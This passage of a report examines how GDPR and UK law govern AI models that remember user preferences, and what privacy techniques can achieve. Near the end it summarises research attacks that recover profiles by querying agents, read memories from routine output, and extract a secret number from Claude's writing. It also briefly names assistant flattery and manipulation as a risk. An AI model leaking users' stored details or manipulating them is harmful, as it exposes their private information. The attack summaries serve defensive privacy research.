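The argument from accumulation is therefore weak when small influences are scattered over many subjects, and much stronger when one feature of a profile repeatedly pushes a person the same way on one important matter. Article 22 could plausibly cover an assistant that encourages an indebted user to borrow every month, but not one that slightly favours quiet restaurants, even after a hundred recommendations. To find out which kind of influence a profile has, a company could compare what users with and without it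 do over several months.

### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The amended *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) no longer generally bans significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A company may make such a decision if it informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The company still needs an ordinary legal ground for using her data, and one of the UK grounds does not allow solely automated decisions of this kind.

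The stricter approach still applies to special category data. If an agent bought insurance partly because of the note about diabetes, it would need the user's explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. Without that consent, the decision would have to be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and in either case also serve a substantial public interest. If the agent bought a piano using only the user's dislike of haggling, the purchase would not need to fall under one of the EU's three exceptions.

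The change does little to clarify the status of ordinary answers, because the British rules also depend on whether a decision has a legal or "similarly significant" effect. But the rules let a minister specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of decision have such an effect. Britain could therefore settle, without waiting for a court, whether a personalised answer about chest pain counts.

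## What the GDPR requires of a system that learns one person's preferences

Under the GDPR, a company may learn that a user likes short answers if it has a legal ground for each use of what it learns, keeps no more than that use requires, and lets her see, correct and remove the result. Suppose the assistant in Lyon has stored the user's ten comparisons, the vector it fitted to them, and the note "probably has diabetes". It has also saved a new note, "is thinking of leaving her job", because she asked whether to resign before finding another.

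### A legal ground for remembering her

Article 6 lists six legal grounds for processing personal data, three of which are realistic for a consumer assistant: a contract with the user, her consent, and the legitimate interests of the company or a third party. According to the EDPB's final *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, no ground ranks above the others, and the company must identify its ground before it starts processing. The choice affects which rights the user can exercise later.

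| Legal ground | Main condition | How she can stop the processing | Right to take her data elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The service objectively needs the data | End the contract or switch the feature off | Yes |
| Consent | Her choice is free, specific, informed and unambiguous | Withdraw consent at any time | Yes |
| Legitimate interests | The use is necessary and her interests do not outweigh it | Object, for reasons arising from her situation | No |

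In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the CJEU held that a company can rely on a contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the contract's purpose. It is not enough that the processing is useful or that the terms mention it. The German competition authority had ordered Facebook to stop combining its users' data with data from Meta's other services and from outside websites without their consent. Meta argued that it had promised users personalised content and needed the data to provide it. Facebook could apparently offer an equivalent network without personalised content, so personalisation did not seem indispensable to the Court, but it left the final decision to the German court.

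An assistant has the same problem, because ChatGPT works with memory turned off, which suggests that memory isn't necessary to provide the service. OpenAI could reply that memory is a service in itself, and that someone who turns it on has asked for this processing. That reply is convincing when the user switches memory on, or saves a request such as "always answer in French", which the assistant cannot follow without storing it. It is much weaker when memory is on by default and the assistant selects what to keep. In Dash and colleagues' data, ChatGPT had created 96% of the saved entries without an explicit request.

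Consent suits an inferred profile better, provided the user has a real choice. In the Meta case, the Court said that users must be free to refuse processing that the contract does not require and still use the service, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Letting users turn off memory and keep using the rest of the assistant would fit this ruling well, but having them accept memory, advertising and training together with a single button would not.

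A company that relies on legitimate interests has to meet three conditions. First, its interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real and present. Second, the company must have no less intrusive way to achieve that interest just as effectively. Third, the user's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest, which depends on how the processing affects her, what she can reasonably expect and what safeguards the company adds. An interest in giving users better answers easily meets the first condition. Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) gives developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of an interest that can be legitimate.

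Necessity is harder to show, and experiments on small datasets bear on it. Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting weights to between five and 50 choices did not improve predictions for new people. A company with similar results could hardly argue that it needs the weights to give better answers. It could also ask the user to write down what she wants, which is less intrusive than inferring it. But PReF did better than people's written instructions in Shenfeld and colleagues' test, although language models did the judging. Necessity is therefore partly an empirical question, which a company cannot answer without comparing its personal model with a shared one.

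The balance between the company's interests and the user's varies from one piece of information to the next. Few people would mind an assistant learning that they like short answers. A user who tells it she plans to resign would probably expect it to remember this when she next asks about her career, but not to mention it while she is sharing her screen with her manager.

OpenAI's European policy lists both contract and legitimate interests as legal grounds for personalising answers. The law allows a company to use different grounds for different operations, but a user needs to know which one covers her notes, because she has a right to object if the processing relies on legitimate interests but not if it relies on contract.

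### Stricter conditions for the diabetes note

To keep the note "probably has diabetes", the company needs an exception under Article 9 as well as a ground under Article 6. Neither a contract nor legitimate interests is among the exceptions, so a consumer assistant will usually need explicit consent. Article 9 applies even if the note is only a guess. According to Korff's (2024) summary of the CJEU's case law, it does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain sensitive information.

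The GDPR has an exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, but it does not cover the question about the diabetes drug, which the user typed in a private chat. The Court reads the exception narrowly even when someone has spoken in public. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a panel discussion. The Court held that this did not entitle Facebook to use other data about his orientation, obtained from outside apps and websites, to personalise his adverts. So even if the user wrote about her diabetes on a public forum, the company would need another exception to build a health profile from her recipes and pharmacy questions.

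The simplest solution is for the assistant to ask the user, for example, "Shall I remember that you have diabetes, so that I can plan your meals?" She then knows what it would store and why, and can say if she was asking for her father. Accepting general terms of service would not count as explicit consent.

What the company should do about the conversation itself is less clear. Answering a question about a diabetes drug involves processing health data, even if the assistant deletes it a minute later. On a strict reading of the GDPR, the company would need explicit consent before answering most medical questions, which would be a nuisance with little benefit to anyone. The case for requiring consent is much stronger when the assistant saves a note about the user's health, because the note lasts for months and can affect unrelated answers.

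### One note, three purposes

The principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not to use the data later in ways incompatible with those purposes. If the user has not consented to a new use and no law provides for it, under Article 6(4) the company must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the user, and what safeguards exist.

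An assistant might save a note that a user is thinking of leaving her job. If she asks for a monthly budget and the assistant suggests saving three months' rent before she resigns, it is using the note for its original purpose.

A recruitment agency might pay to reach people who are about to resign. Meta relied on legitimate interests for this kind of advertising and lost, because the Court held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect that it will personalise adverts from their data without their consent. An AI company that sells adverts is in much the same position, and its users may have told it more about themselves. OpenAI already asks its users for that consent.

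Consent does not remove every limit. In *Schrems v Meta*, the Court also held that data minimisation prevents a platform such as Facebook from basing advertising on all the personal data it has collected, from any source, without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. So even a user who has agreed to personalised adverts has not allowed the company to use everything it has saved about them.

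Using her conversation about resigning to train the company's next shared model is harder to justify. The training helps other users more than it helps her, and the model could expose details about her if it memorised them. In the Meta case, the Court accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this interest would outweigh those of Facebook's users, given the scale of the processing and what they could expect. The EDPB's 2024 opinion allows companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop AI models if they meet all three conditions. Removing names and sensitive passages, and giving users an easy way to refuse before training begins, would help a company meet them.

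The Digital Markets Act also restricts how the biggest platforms use personal data from one core service in another without the user's consent. CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* says this restriction can limit the use of legitimate interests to build a training dataset. If one of these companies runs both a video platform and an assistant, it may therefore need users' consent before it trains the assistant on what they watch.

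### Whether tiny data are minimal data

Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. A developer might argue that a method that learns from ten choices inherently meets this requirement.

Ten comparisons are far less data than the years of browsing and messages that advertising systems collect. Because people answer inconsistently, ten answers can probably separate users into only a few types. A stranger who obtained a vector of two weights would learn almost nothing about the user it describes.

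But the method also needs other people's data. Suppose the company learns its base reward functions from 10,000 people who made 50 comparisons each. That is half a million comparisons, or 50,000 for each one that the new user supplies. Each of the 10,000 contributors has the same rights as the new user, and the company has to justify using their data too. This is true even though collecting the data once and using it to serve everybody is efficient. With ten million users, the shared data amount to one comparison for every 20 users.

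A developer may be able to use synthetic data in place of data from some real people. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (draft, July 2026) suggests that developers consider synthetic data before they collect personal data, and filter or pseudonymise what they do collect. The draft concerns scraping, but the same reasoning applies to learning preferences. FSPO, for example, learned from synthetic comparisons alone. Simulated users are more consistent than real ones, though, so a developer might have to accept a less accurate system or recruit some paid volunteers.

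The number of facts is also a poor measure of how much they reveal. The assistant inferred diabetes from just two questions, and one comparison about a rent cap can reveal a political opinion. If the user's preferences for brevity or agreement are similar on both topics, PReF could learn them from questions about films, which would be less intrusive than questions about rent caps.

Working from very little data makes minimisation easier, but the company still has to show that it needs each item. If a shared model does equally well, the company needs none of her ten choices for this purpose, and if five choices do as well as ten, it needs only five. The company can apply the same test to how long it keeps data. The note about leaving her job is useful for a few months but misleading after she has resigned, so an expiry date would benefit her and help the company comply with the principle of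 storage limitation.

### What she can see, correct and take away

When the company collects a user's data, it must tell her its purposes and legal grounds, who will receive the data, how long it will keep them and what rights she has. If she makes a request under those rights, the company normally has one month to respond. The form of a useful response depends on where her profile is stored.

| Right | Memory note | User vector | Adapter |
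|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A readable copy | The weights, with an explanation of what they multiply | The weights mean little, so she also needs the training data and a description of their effects |
| Correction | Rewrite the sentence | Change a weight or fit the vector again | Train again on corrected data |
| Erasure | Delete the note and the chats that could recreate it | Delete the vector and the comparisons | Delete the adapter, or train it again without one item |
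| Portability | What she supplied, but probably not inferences | Her comparisons, but probably not the weights | Her chats, but probably not the weights |

A user's right of access covers what the system infers about her as well as what she typed, since both are personal data. This right applies even when the system only personalises ordinary answers. The controller has a stronger duty to explain decisions covered by Article 22, which are those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects.

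The leading case on the duty to explain automated decisions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company might meet the standard by explaining how far different data would have changed the result. If it believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

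Suppose Article 22 applies to the agent that bought a piano without haggling. A good explanation of the purchase would be: "I accepted €900 because you paid the asking price in your last four purchases. If you had bargained in two of them, I would have made a lower offer." The regression formula and a list of weights would not explain it. The explanation also has to be true of the system. A language model asked to explain the purchase can produce a plausible reason that did not affect the price, so the company would have to check the explanation by changing the data and running the system again.

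This is easy for a small vector. If the user in Lyon had picked the short, agreeing response five times out of ten instead of eight, PReF would have given both brevity and agreement a weight of zero. An adapter has tens of thousands of weights and can't be explained this simply, which is a good reason not to use one for decisions with serious effects.

Inferred preferences are harder to correct, because it isn't obvious what would make one inaccurate. The user's ten choices accurately record what she picked. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the CJEU said that an exam candidate could not use the right of correction to change wrong answers, since they show what he knew at the time. Similarly, the user cannot insist that she picked a long response when she picked a short one.

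The company can, however, revise what it inferred from those choices. Suppose she tells the company, "I like short answers, but I don't want you to agree with me." It could hold her weight on agreement at zero and refit the vector to the same ten choices. Her weight on brevity would rise from 0.54 to 0.90, and her weight on agreement would drop from 0.54 to zero. Both vectors fit her choices about equally well, so the company has little reason to prefer its own guess to her statement.

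The company has a better argument if the user's later choices clearly contradict what she says, for instance if she keeps picking long responses that agree with her over short ones that object. It could then argue that the weight correctly predicts her choices. The Article 29 Working Party gives a similar example, in which a clinic's system places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. This can be statistically correct even if the patient never becomes ill, but the patient may add a statement to the record. An assistant's profile, though, is meant to serve the user, and a system that predicts what she will click may not give her what she has said she wants. The most sensible response is to record both the inference and her statement, and to follow her statement, at least on whether to correct her. She can ask the company to stop using a disputed inference while checking it.

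The right to portability is limited to data that the user has provided and that the company processes under a contract or with her consent. The Working Party counts data observed from her use of a service as provided, but not data the company derives from it. So she could take her comparisons to a rival, but probably not her vector. The vector would be of little use to the rival, because its weights multiply base functions that only the first company has.

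If the company relies on legitimate interests, she can object for reasons specific to her situation, for example because her employer can see the account containing the note about resigning. The company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. She can always stop the use of her data for direct marketing without giving a reason.

A user can ask for erasure when the company no longer needs her data, when she withdraws consent and no other legal ground applies, when she objects successfully, or when the processing was unlawful from the start. Deleting the assistant's note about her is not enough if the assistant can recreate it from an old chat. Removing the influence of her data from a shared model is a separate technical problem.

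### Risk assessments, children and people who never signed up

A company must carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The Article 29 Working Party listed nine signs of high risk and advised that processing with two of them will usually need an assessment. An assistant with memory has several: it evaluates people, uses new technology, operates on a large scale and is likely to collect sensitive data. The scale is large even if the company holds very little data on each user, because it holds notes on millions of people. In the assessment, the company must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary, identify the risks and set out what it will do about them. For an assistant, those risks should include flattery and manipulation, which a standard security review would miss. If a high risk remains, the company must consult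 the data protection authority before it starts processing.

The GDPR gives children extra protection. When a company relies on consent for an online service, a parent has to give or authorise it for a child under 16, or under a lower age set by the member state, which is 15 in France. The balancing test for legitimate interests also gives special weight to children's interests, and the GDPR's preamble calls for particular care when children's data is used for marketing or to create profiles. The company often doesn't know a user's age. Estimating it from her chats would be another inference about her, and a wrong estimate could deny an adult features she wants. Keeping memory off until the company has reasonable evidence of her age would avoid much of the problem, but it would make the assistant less convenient for adults.

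An assistant's memory can also contain information about people who do not use it. Suppose the user writes that her friend Claire is getting divorced and has started taking antidepressants. Claire has no contract with the company and has not consented to anything, so legitimate interests are the only realistic ground for keeping information about her. For the antidepressants, the company also needs an Article 9 exception, and it's hard to see which one would apply. The company could instead save "is supporting a friend through a divorce", which would still help the assistant answer later questions.

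The company would normally have to inform Claire that it holds data about her. Under the EDPB's scraping draft, a controller may not have to inform people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and that exception could apply here. Contacting Claire might also harm the user's privacy by revealing what the user had said about her. Claire can ask for a copy of her data, but the company would have to find the right Claire among millions of chats and protect the user's confidentiality when it answered. In practice, not saving her details protects her much better than any right she could use afterwards.

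### What regulators have said about agents and memory

Agents make this problem larger, because one user who connects a mailbox gives the company messages from everyone who has written to her. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) warned in a statement on 4 December 2026 that these people are unlikely to know about the agent or what it can read. Several companies had planned to train their models on data from private messages that agents or other personalised tools had accessed. The DPC told them that such training does not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. Several also made commitments about special category data, which they may use for training only in full compliance with the GDPR, and talks on that subject continue.

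This is the clearest position any European regulator has taken on personalised agents, but the DPC names no companies and gives no detailed legal reasoning, and no court has tested its view. Its statement concerns training, so it doesn't settle when an agent may read a friend's email to answer a question. It also doesn't rule out training on other personal data, since the DPC reminds people of their right to opt out.

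The commitments are typical of how the authority works. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a September report on its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025, describes a voluntary process in which the authority tries to influence a product before its European launch. This process is separate from formal inquiries and can prevent harm earlier than a fine would, but outsiders learn little about what the company proposed or why the authority accepted the final version.

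Other bodies have moved towards rules on memory without creating binding ones. In July 2026 the CNIL and CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy, published an exploratory note on persistent memory. The AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority, has issued guidance on agents. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has drafted guidelines that cover chatbot memory, agents and leaks of training data. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the organisation planned to adopt them in November, though adoption would not give them the force of the GDPR.

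### The Digital Omnibus is not yet law

The GDPR may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. In *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, Rijo (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position (ST-14756-2026) on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to consider and has not adopted a position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects it to do so in February 2027. The institutions must then negotiate a common text, so none of these changes is law yet and any of them could still be dropped.

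The most disputed proposal is the Commission's new Article 88c, which would recognise the development and operation of AI as a possible legitimate interest. Member states rejected it in April 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* called this an explicit stance against the article. It returned in September as Article 88bis in a leaked draft from the Irish Presidency. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European teachers' unions, urged governments to reject it because it would let companies train AI on students' and teachers' data. The Council kept the article in October.

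Supporters say the article would change little. Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, told RTÉ that companies can already rely on legitimate interests for AI, subject to conditions, because the EDPB said so in its 2024 opinion. Writing this into law would give companies more certainty than an opinion can.

The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the Council's version would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. It considers the added references to the right to object and to technical and organisational measures worthless, because those duties apply anyway. By contrast, Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test would remain, because it is part of the legal ground the article refers to, and that the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground.

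If Cornelißen is correct about the right to object, noyb is wrong that the reference adds nothing, because a user could then object even when the company relies on a contract. The Council's text may still be weaker than the Commission's. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, the Commission's version included an unconditional right to object. The balancing test would formally remain, but a company could argue that lawmakers had already decided that the balance usually favours AI. noyb's fear is therefore a reasonable prediction of how companies would use the article, but "automatically lawful" seems to overstate what the article would require.

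The word "operation" is important for personalised assistants. If it includes remembering a user in order to answer her, the article could support memory as well as training. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a Brussels think tank's assessment of the Commission's proposal, criticised the proposal for leaving the term undefined.

The data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, see no need for such an article. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint opinion 2/2026* (2026), adopted in February, reasons that existing law already allows companies to rely on legitimate interests, according to the summary in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. They also opposed narrowing the definition of personal data. The Council followed them on the definition, but not on AI. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected from the other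 side in June, complaining that the Council was removing real reforms and giving more power to the regulators whose strict readings of the law had made reform necessary.

The Council would also allow a narrow exception for special category data that end up in AI training by accident. According to Cornelißen, a company could not collect such data deliberately. It would have to delete any it found or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would not cover the diabetes note, because the assistant wrote it on purpose. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that an earlier draft, from May, would have excluded data from users' prompts from the exception.

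Two smaller changes could affect user profiles. The Council would write into the GDPR that pseudonymised data are not personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, much as the CJEU held in *EDPS v SRB*. A research institute that received coded user vectors and could not identify the users could then be more confident that it was not handling personal data. The Council would also make it easier for companies to refuse access requests that are unfounded or excessive. If companies read those words broadly, this could obstruct research such as Dash and colleagues' study, which depended on users' access requests.

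The Commission also wanted to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The provider of the piano-buying agent would then no longer have to explain why nobody at the company could have approved the price. The change may not be adopted. In a separate March analysis, EDRi (2026) welcomed a Council draft that appeared to keep the structure of Article 22. In June, a draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

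## What privacy techniques can and cannot protect

A company can also design its assistant to reveal less about a user. The company can add noise when learning from many people's data, keep each profile on its owner's phone, or delete data on request. How much these measures help depends on who is trying to learn about the user: the company, another user, or someone who receives an email the user's assistant wrote.

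### A limit on one person's influence

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what a system outputs. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in the data of a single user, including everything she contributed. Under the definition that Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, use, a randomised procedure M is private at the level of a whole user if, for every such pair and every set of outputs E,

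Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, set to zero in these examples. At ε = 0.1, her data can make an output at most 11% more likely. At ε = 1, it can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 10, about 22,000 times. Xu's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* describes ε = 10 as a reasonable guarantee and ε = 1 as a strong one. The formula covers the worst case, and real attacks usually do less well. A system with ε = 10 may therefore be fairly safe, but the formula alone doesn't show it.

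The definition conflicts with personalisation if it applies to what the user herself receives. Suppose the user in Lyon is equally likely to prefer short or long answers. Let a be the probability that the system gives her a short answer if she likes short ones, and b the probability that it does so if she likes long ones. Differential privacy requires a ≤ e^ε b and 1 − b ≤ e^ε(1 − a). Adding these together shows that the system's average chance of being right, (a + 1 − b)/2, is at most

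e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

If a user is equally likely to have either of two preferences, a differentially private system can guess hers correctly at most 52% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 73% at ε = 1. To be right 95% of the time, it needs an ε of at least 2.9. A personalised answer has to depend heavily on the user's data, and differential privacy limits that dependence when ε is small.

The same formula applies when a phone adds noise to her choices before sending them. In randomised response, the phone sometimes reports the opposite of what she chose. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, note that a user's ε has to be divided among her answers. With ε = 1 and ten answers, each gets 0.1, so the phone reports her real choice only 52% of the time. If her choices match her lasting taste 80% of the time, the ten reports carry less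 than a hundredth of a bit about it, compared with up to 2.8 bits without noise. The company could still learn about the population, because ten such reports from each of a million users would let it estimate how often people choose the shorter response with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

### Protecting her from other users

Joint differential privacy makes use of this difference. It applies the limit only to what everyone else receives, which Bietti and colleagues write as M₋ᵢ:

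Pr[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ E] + δ,

where D and D′ differ only in user i's data. Her own assistant may depend on her answers as much as it likes. Even if all the other users pooled their data and their personal models, they could learn little about her, as long as she doesn't reveal her own model.

Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily (2025), in *Private Model Personalization Revisited*, describe a system of this kind. Applied to base reward functions and user vectors, it would work as follows:

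1. The server sends the current base functions to every phone.
2. Each phone fits its owner's vector to some of her answers. It uses other answers to work out how the base functions should change.
3. The system shrinks any proposed change that exceeds a fixed size, so that no user counts for too much.
4. The server averages the changes, adds random noise and updates the base functions.
5. After many rounds, the server publishes the final functions. Each phone fits a new vector to answers it has held back, and keeps that vector to itself.

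The noise needed for a given ε is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of users, so a hundred times as many users need only a hundredth of the noise. Leaving out constants and some other factors, the error for a typical user is

d²k/(n²ε²) + d/(nm) + k/m,

where d is the number of raw features, k the number of base functions and m the number of answers per user. Only the first term comes from privacy, and it shrinks quickly as users join. The last term depends on neither ε nor n. With five base functions and ten answers it is 0.5, however many other people take part. Privacy is therefore not the main reason why ten answers are too few. Snedeker and colleagues proved this for predicting numerical scores, not comparisons, and assumed far more answers than base functions, so the formula is only a rough guide here.

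One of the omitted factors makes the first two terms larger when few users reveal a particular preference, so noise is likely to hide rare preferences first. If only a few hundred people in a million care whether an assistant says *vous* or *tu*, a private system may never learn a base function for that preference.

The guarantee covers only what the company publishes, not what it can see, because in this scheme the server receives each phone's proposed change before adding the noise. Cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum of many phones' changes can close this gap.

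The strength of a guarantee also depends on whether it protects a user or a single record. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary training, but its method protects only one comparison at a time. If each comparison has ε = 1, someone who contributes ten has only the weaker guarantee of ε = 10. Zhang and colleagues protect all of a user's choices but treat the prompts as public. That is sensible when raters judge prepared questions, but it leaves users' own questions unprotected, including one that mentions a user's diabetes drug.

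Developers don't have to add noise at every stage of training. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) make only the reward model private and derive the assistant from it. The assistant keeps the privacy guarantee as long as later training doesn't use the private choices again. On one common dataset, this worked better than earlier private methods.

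### What still leaves the phone

In federated learning, phones train a shared model by sending model updates instead of their users' data. Google's Gboard keyboard has used this method since a first trial in 2017. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees by then, and that Google required such guarantees for future launches. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes adding synthetic data to this training. But suggesting the next word is a much smaller task than answering questions, and a phone can do it alone.

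Apple runs many of its AI features on the device but sends harder requests to servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple says it does not store the data there and cannot access it. Since June 2026 there has been a third level. The Next Web reports that the rebuilt Siri can also send requests to a 1.2-trillion-parameter model, based on Google's Gemini, in Google's cloud, and that Apple says it never stores these requests. If Apple keeps these promises, a user is well protected, but her harder questions still leave the phone. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says Apple may also use her IP address to estimate her location.

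Keeping everything on the device lowers answer quality. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi, 2026) compared four arrangements on people's questions, using each person's earlier questions as a profile. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well it covered what the person wanted.

| Arrangement | Qwen 2.5 models | Gemma 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the device, with the profile | 0.395 | 0.535 |
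| Large model on the server, without the profile | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| Both models together, profile stays on the device | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Large model on the server, with the profile | 0.492 | 0.640 |

The small model did worse with the profile than the large one did without it. When the two are combined, the large model runs on the server and drafts ten tokens at a time from the question alone. The small model reads the profile and checks each token. If it gives a token less than 5% of the probability it gives its first choice, it replaces the token and the large model continues from there. The small model wrote only about 9% of the text.

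Salemi then tested what the provider could learn from the question and the finished answer. An attacking model tried to pick the user's profile out of five similar ones. It was right 24% of the time, compared with 22.5% from the question alone and 20% by chance. When the other four profiles were chosen at random, the model could identify the user's profile from the question alone nearly every time. Hiding the profile therefore does little to protect someone whose questions already identify her. The method also needs a server that lets the phone edit a half-written answer, which the commercial services did not allow.

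*Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) keeps each user's adapter on her device and shares only the base model. Its accuracy is close to that of fully shared training. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) simulates 40 users in four equal groups with opposing tastes. The shared reward model was right 50% of the time at first and 93% after ten steps of training on each user's own data.

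However, each simulated user had about 1,200 comparisons, so ten steps does not mean ten comparisons. The advantage also weakened when some groups were smaller, because the shared model leaned towards the majority. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) identifies scarce local data as a basic obstacle, because when a user has little data, the pull towards the general pattern outweighs that user's own choices.

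The changes that phones send can also reveal the data behind them. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that rebuilds training text from an adapter's gradients, the numbers used to update its weights. Larger adapters captured more of the text. The attacker can be anyone who sees a single phone's gradients, including the server unless the phones encrypt them or add noise first.

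### What attackers have recovered from profiles

Experiments show that stolen or shared adapters can reveal something about their training data. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters on public datasets in five areas, such as medicine and computer code. A classifier then predicted the area of adapters whose datasets were left out of its training data. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 42% of the time using statistics of the adapter's weights (possibly by chance, given only 18 datasets), 61% using the model's internal activations, and 64% using its answers to neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine."

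Keeping an adapter file secret doesn't hide its subject from someone who can query the model. Each adapter was trained on about 1.5 million tokens, far more than a few weeks of chat, so the figures may not apply to personal adapters. Better tools can probably extract more information from the weights, since *W2T* (2026) predicted attributes of the training data from the weights alone.

An attacker may also try to find out whether a particular message was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) found that such attacks reveal more when the attacker can compare the tuned model with the original, which is often public. Of the four defences tested, only two reduced the risk while keeping the model useful: randomly switching off parts of the network during tuning, and excluding certain layers from tuning.

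Memory systems often store an embedding of each note, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, to find relevant notes later. Embeddings offer weak protection if someone copies the database. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained models to turn embeddings back into text. With one commercial embedding model, they recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization, and 24.5% of general ones.

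A user vector with two or eight weights is too short to hold a sentence. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) replaces each user's adapter with eight numbers. This leaves much less data to steal, but the paper warns that the numbers and the user history behind them still need protection.

Some attackers need no access to the profile. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assumed an outsider who deals with a user's agent normally, as a caterer or colleague might. Suppose the outsider asks the agent to suggest a restaurant, without mentioning diet, and it suggests only vegetarian places. If it also chooses vegetarian food when the outsider asks it to arrange catering, the profile probably records that the user is vegetarian.

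This attack scored 0.62 with up to 16 follow-up requests, on a scale where 1 means recovering every stored fact with no false claims. The best earlier attack scored 0.10. The new attack scored 0.50 with only three requests on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. The rates for real users are probably lower, because the users were invented and, in the commercial test, the researchers attacked only facts they knew the service had kept. Filtering individual responses left much of the information recoverable. Stricter control across a whole conversation worked better but made the agent less useful.

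Memories can also affect text that never mentions them. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that saw only Claude Opus 4.6's routine writing for a user. The attacker had first practised on the same model with known memories. For 15 memories about one invented user, it detected 64% of those present and wrongly reported 32% of those absent, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

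In a separate test, the researchers told models to keep a number secret, and an attacker recovered four-digit secrets from Claude's other output 82% of the time. Claude tended to avoid the secret number when it wrote other numbers, which revealed it. More forceful instructions to protect the number made it easier to recover.

These attacks show a limit of joint differential privacy, which protects a user only while her personalised output stays with her. An agent that writes to other people routinely sends them that output. A safer agent would load only the memories needed for each task, so that a message to a caterer could reflect her diet but not her plans to resign.

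A user can also reveal less. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword users' questions so that the sensitive details no longer pointed to the person asking. For example, "Can I drink wine with my diabetes drug?" might become a question about the drug in general. More than 94% of the reworded questions avoided linking the sensitive details to the user while keeping roughly the same meaning, although the team judged this with its own imitation of ChatGPT's memory.

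### Deleting a note, a vector and an influence

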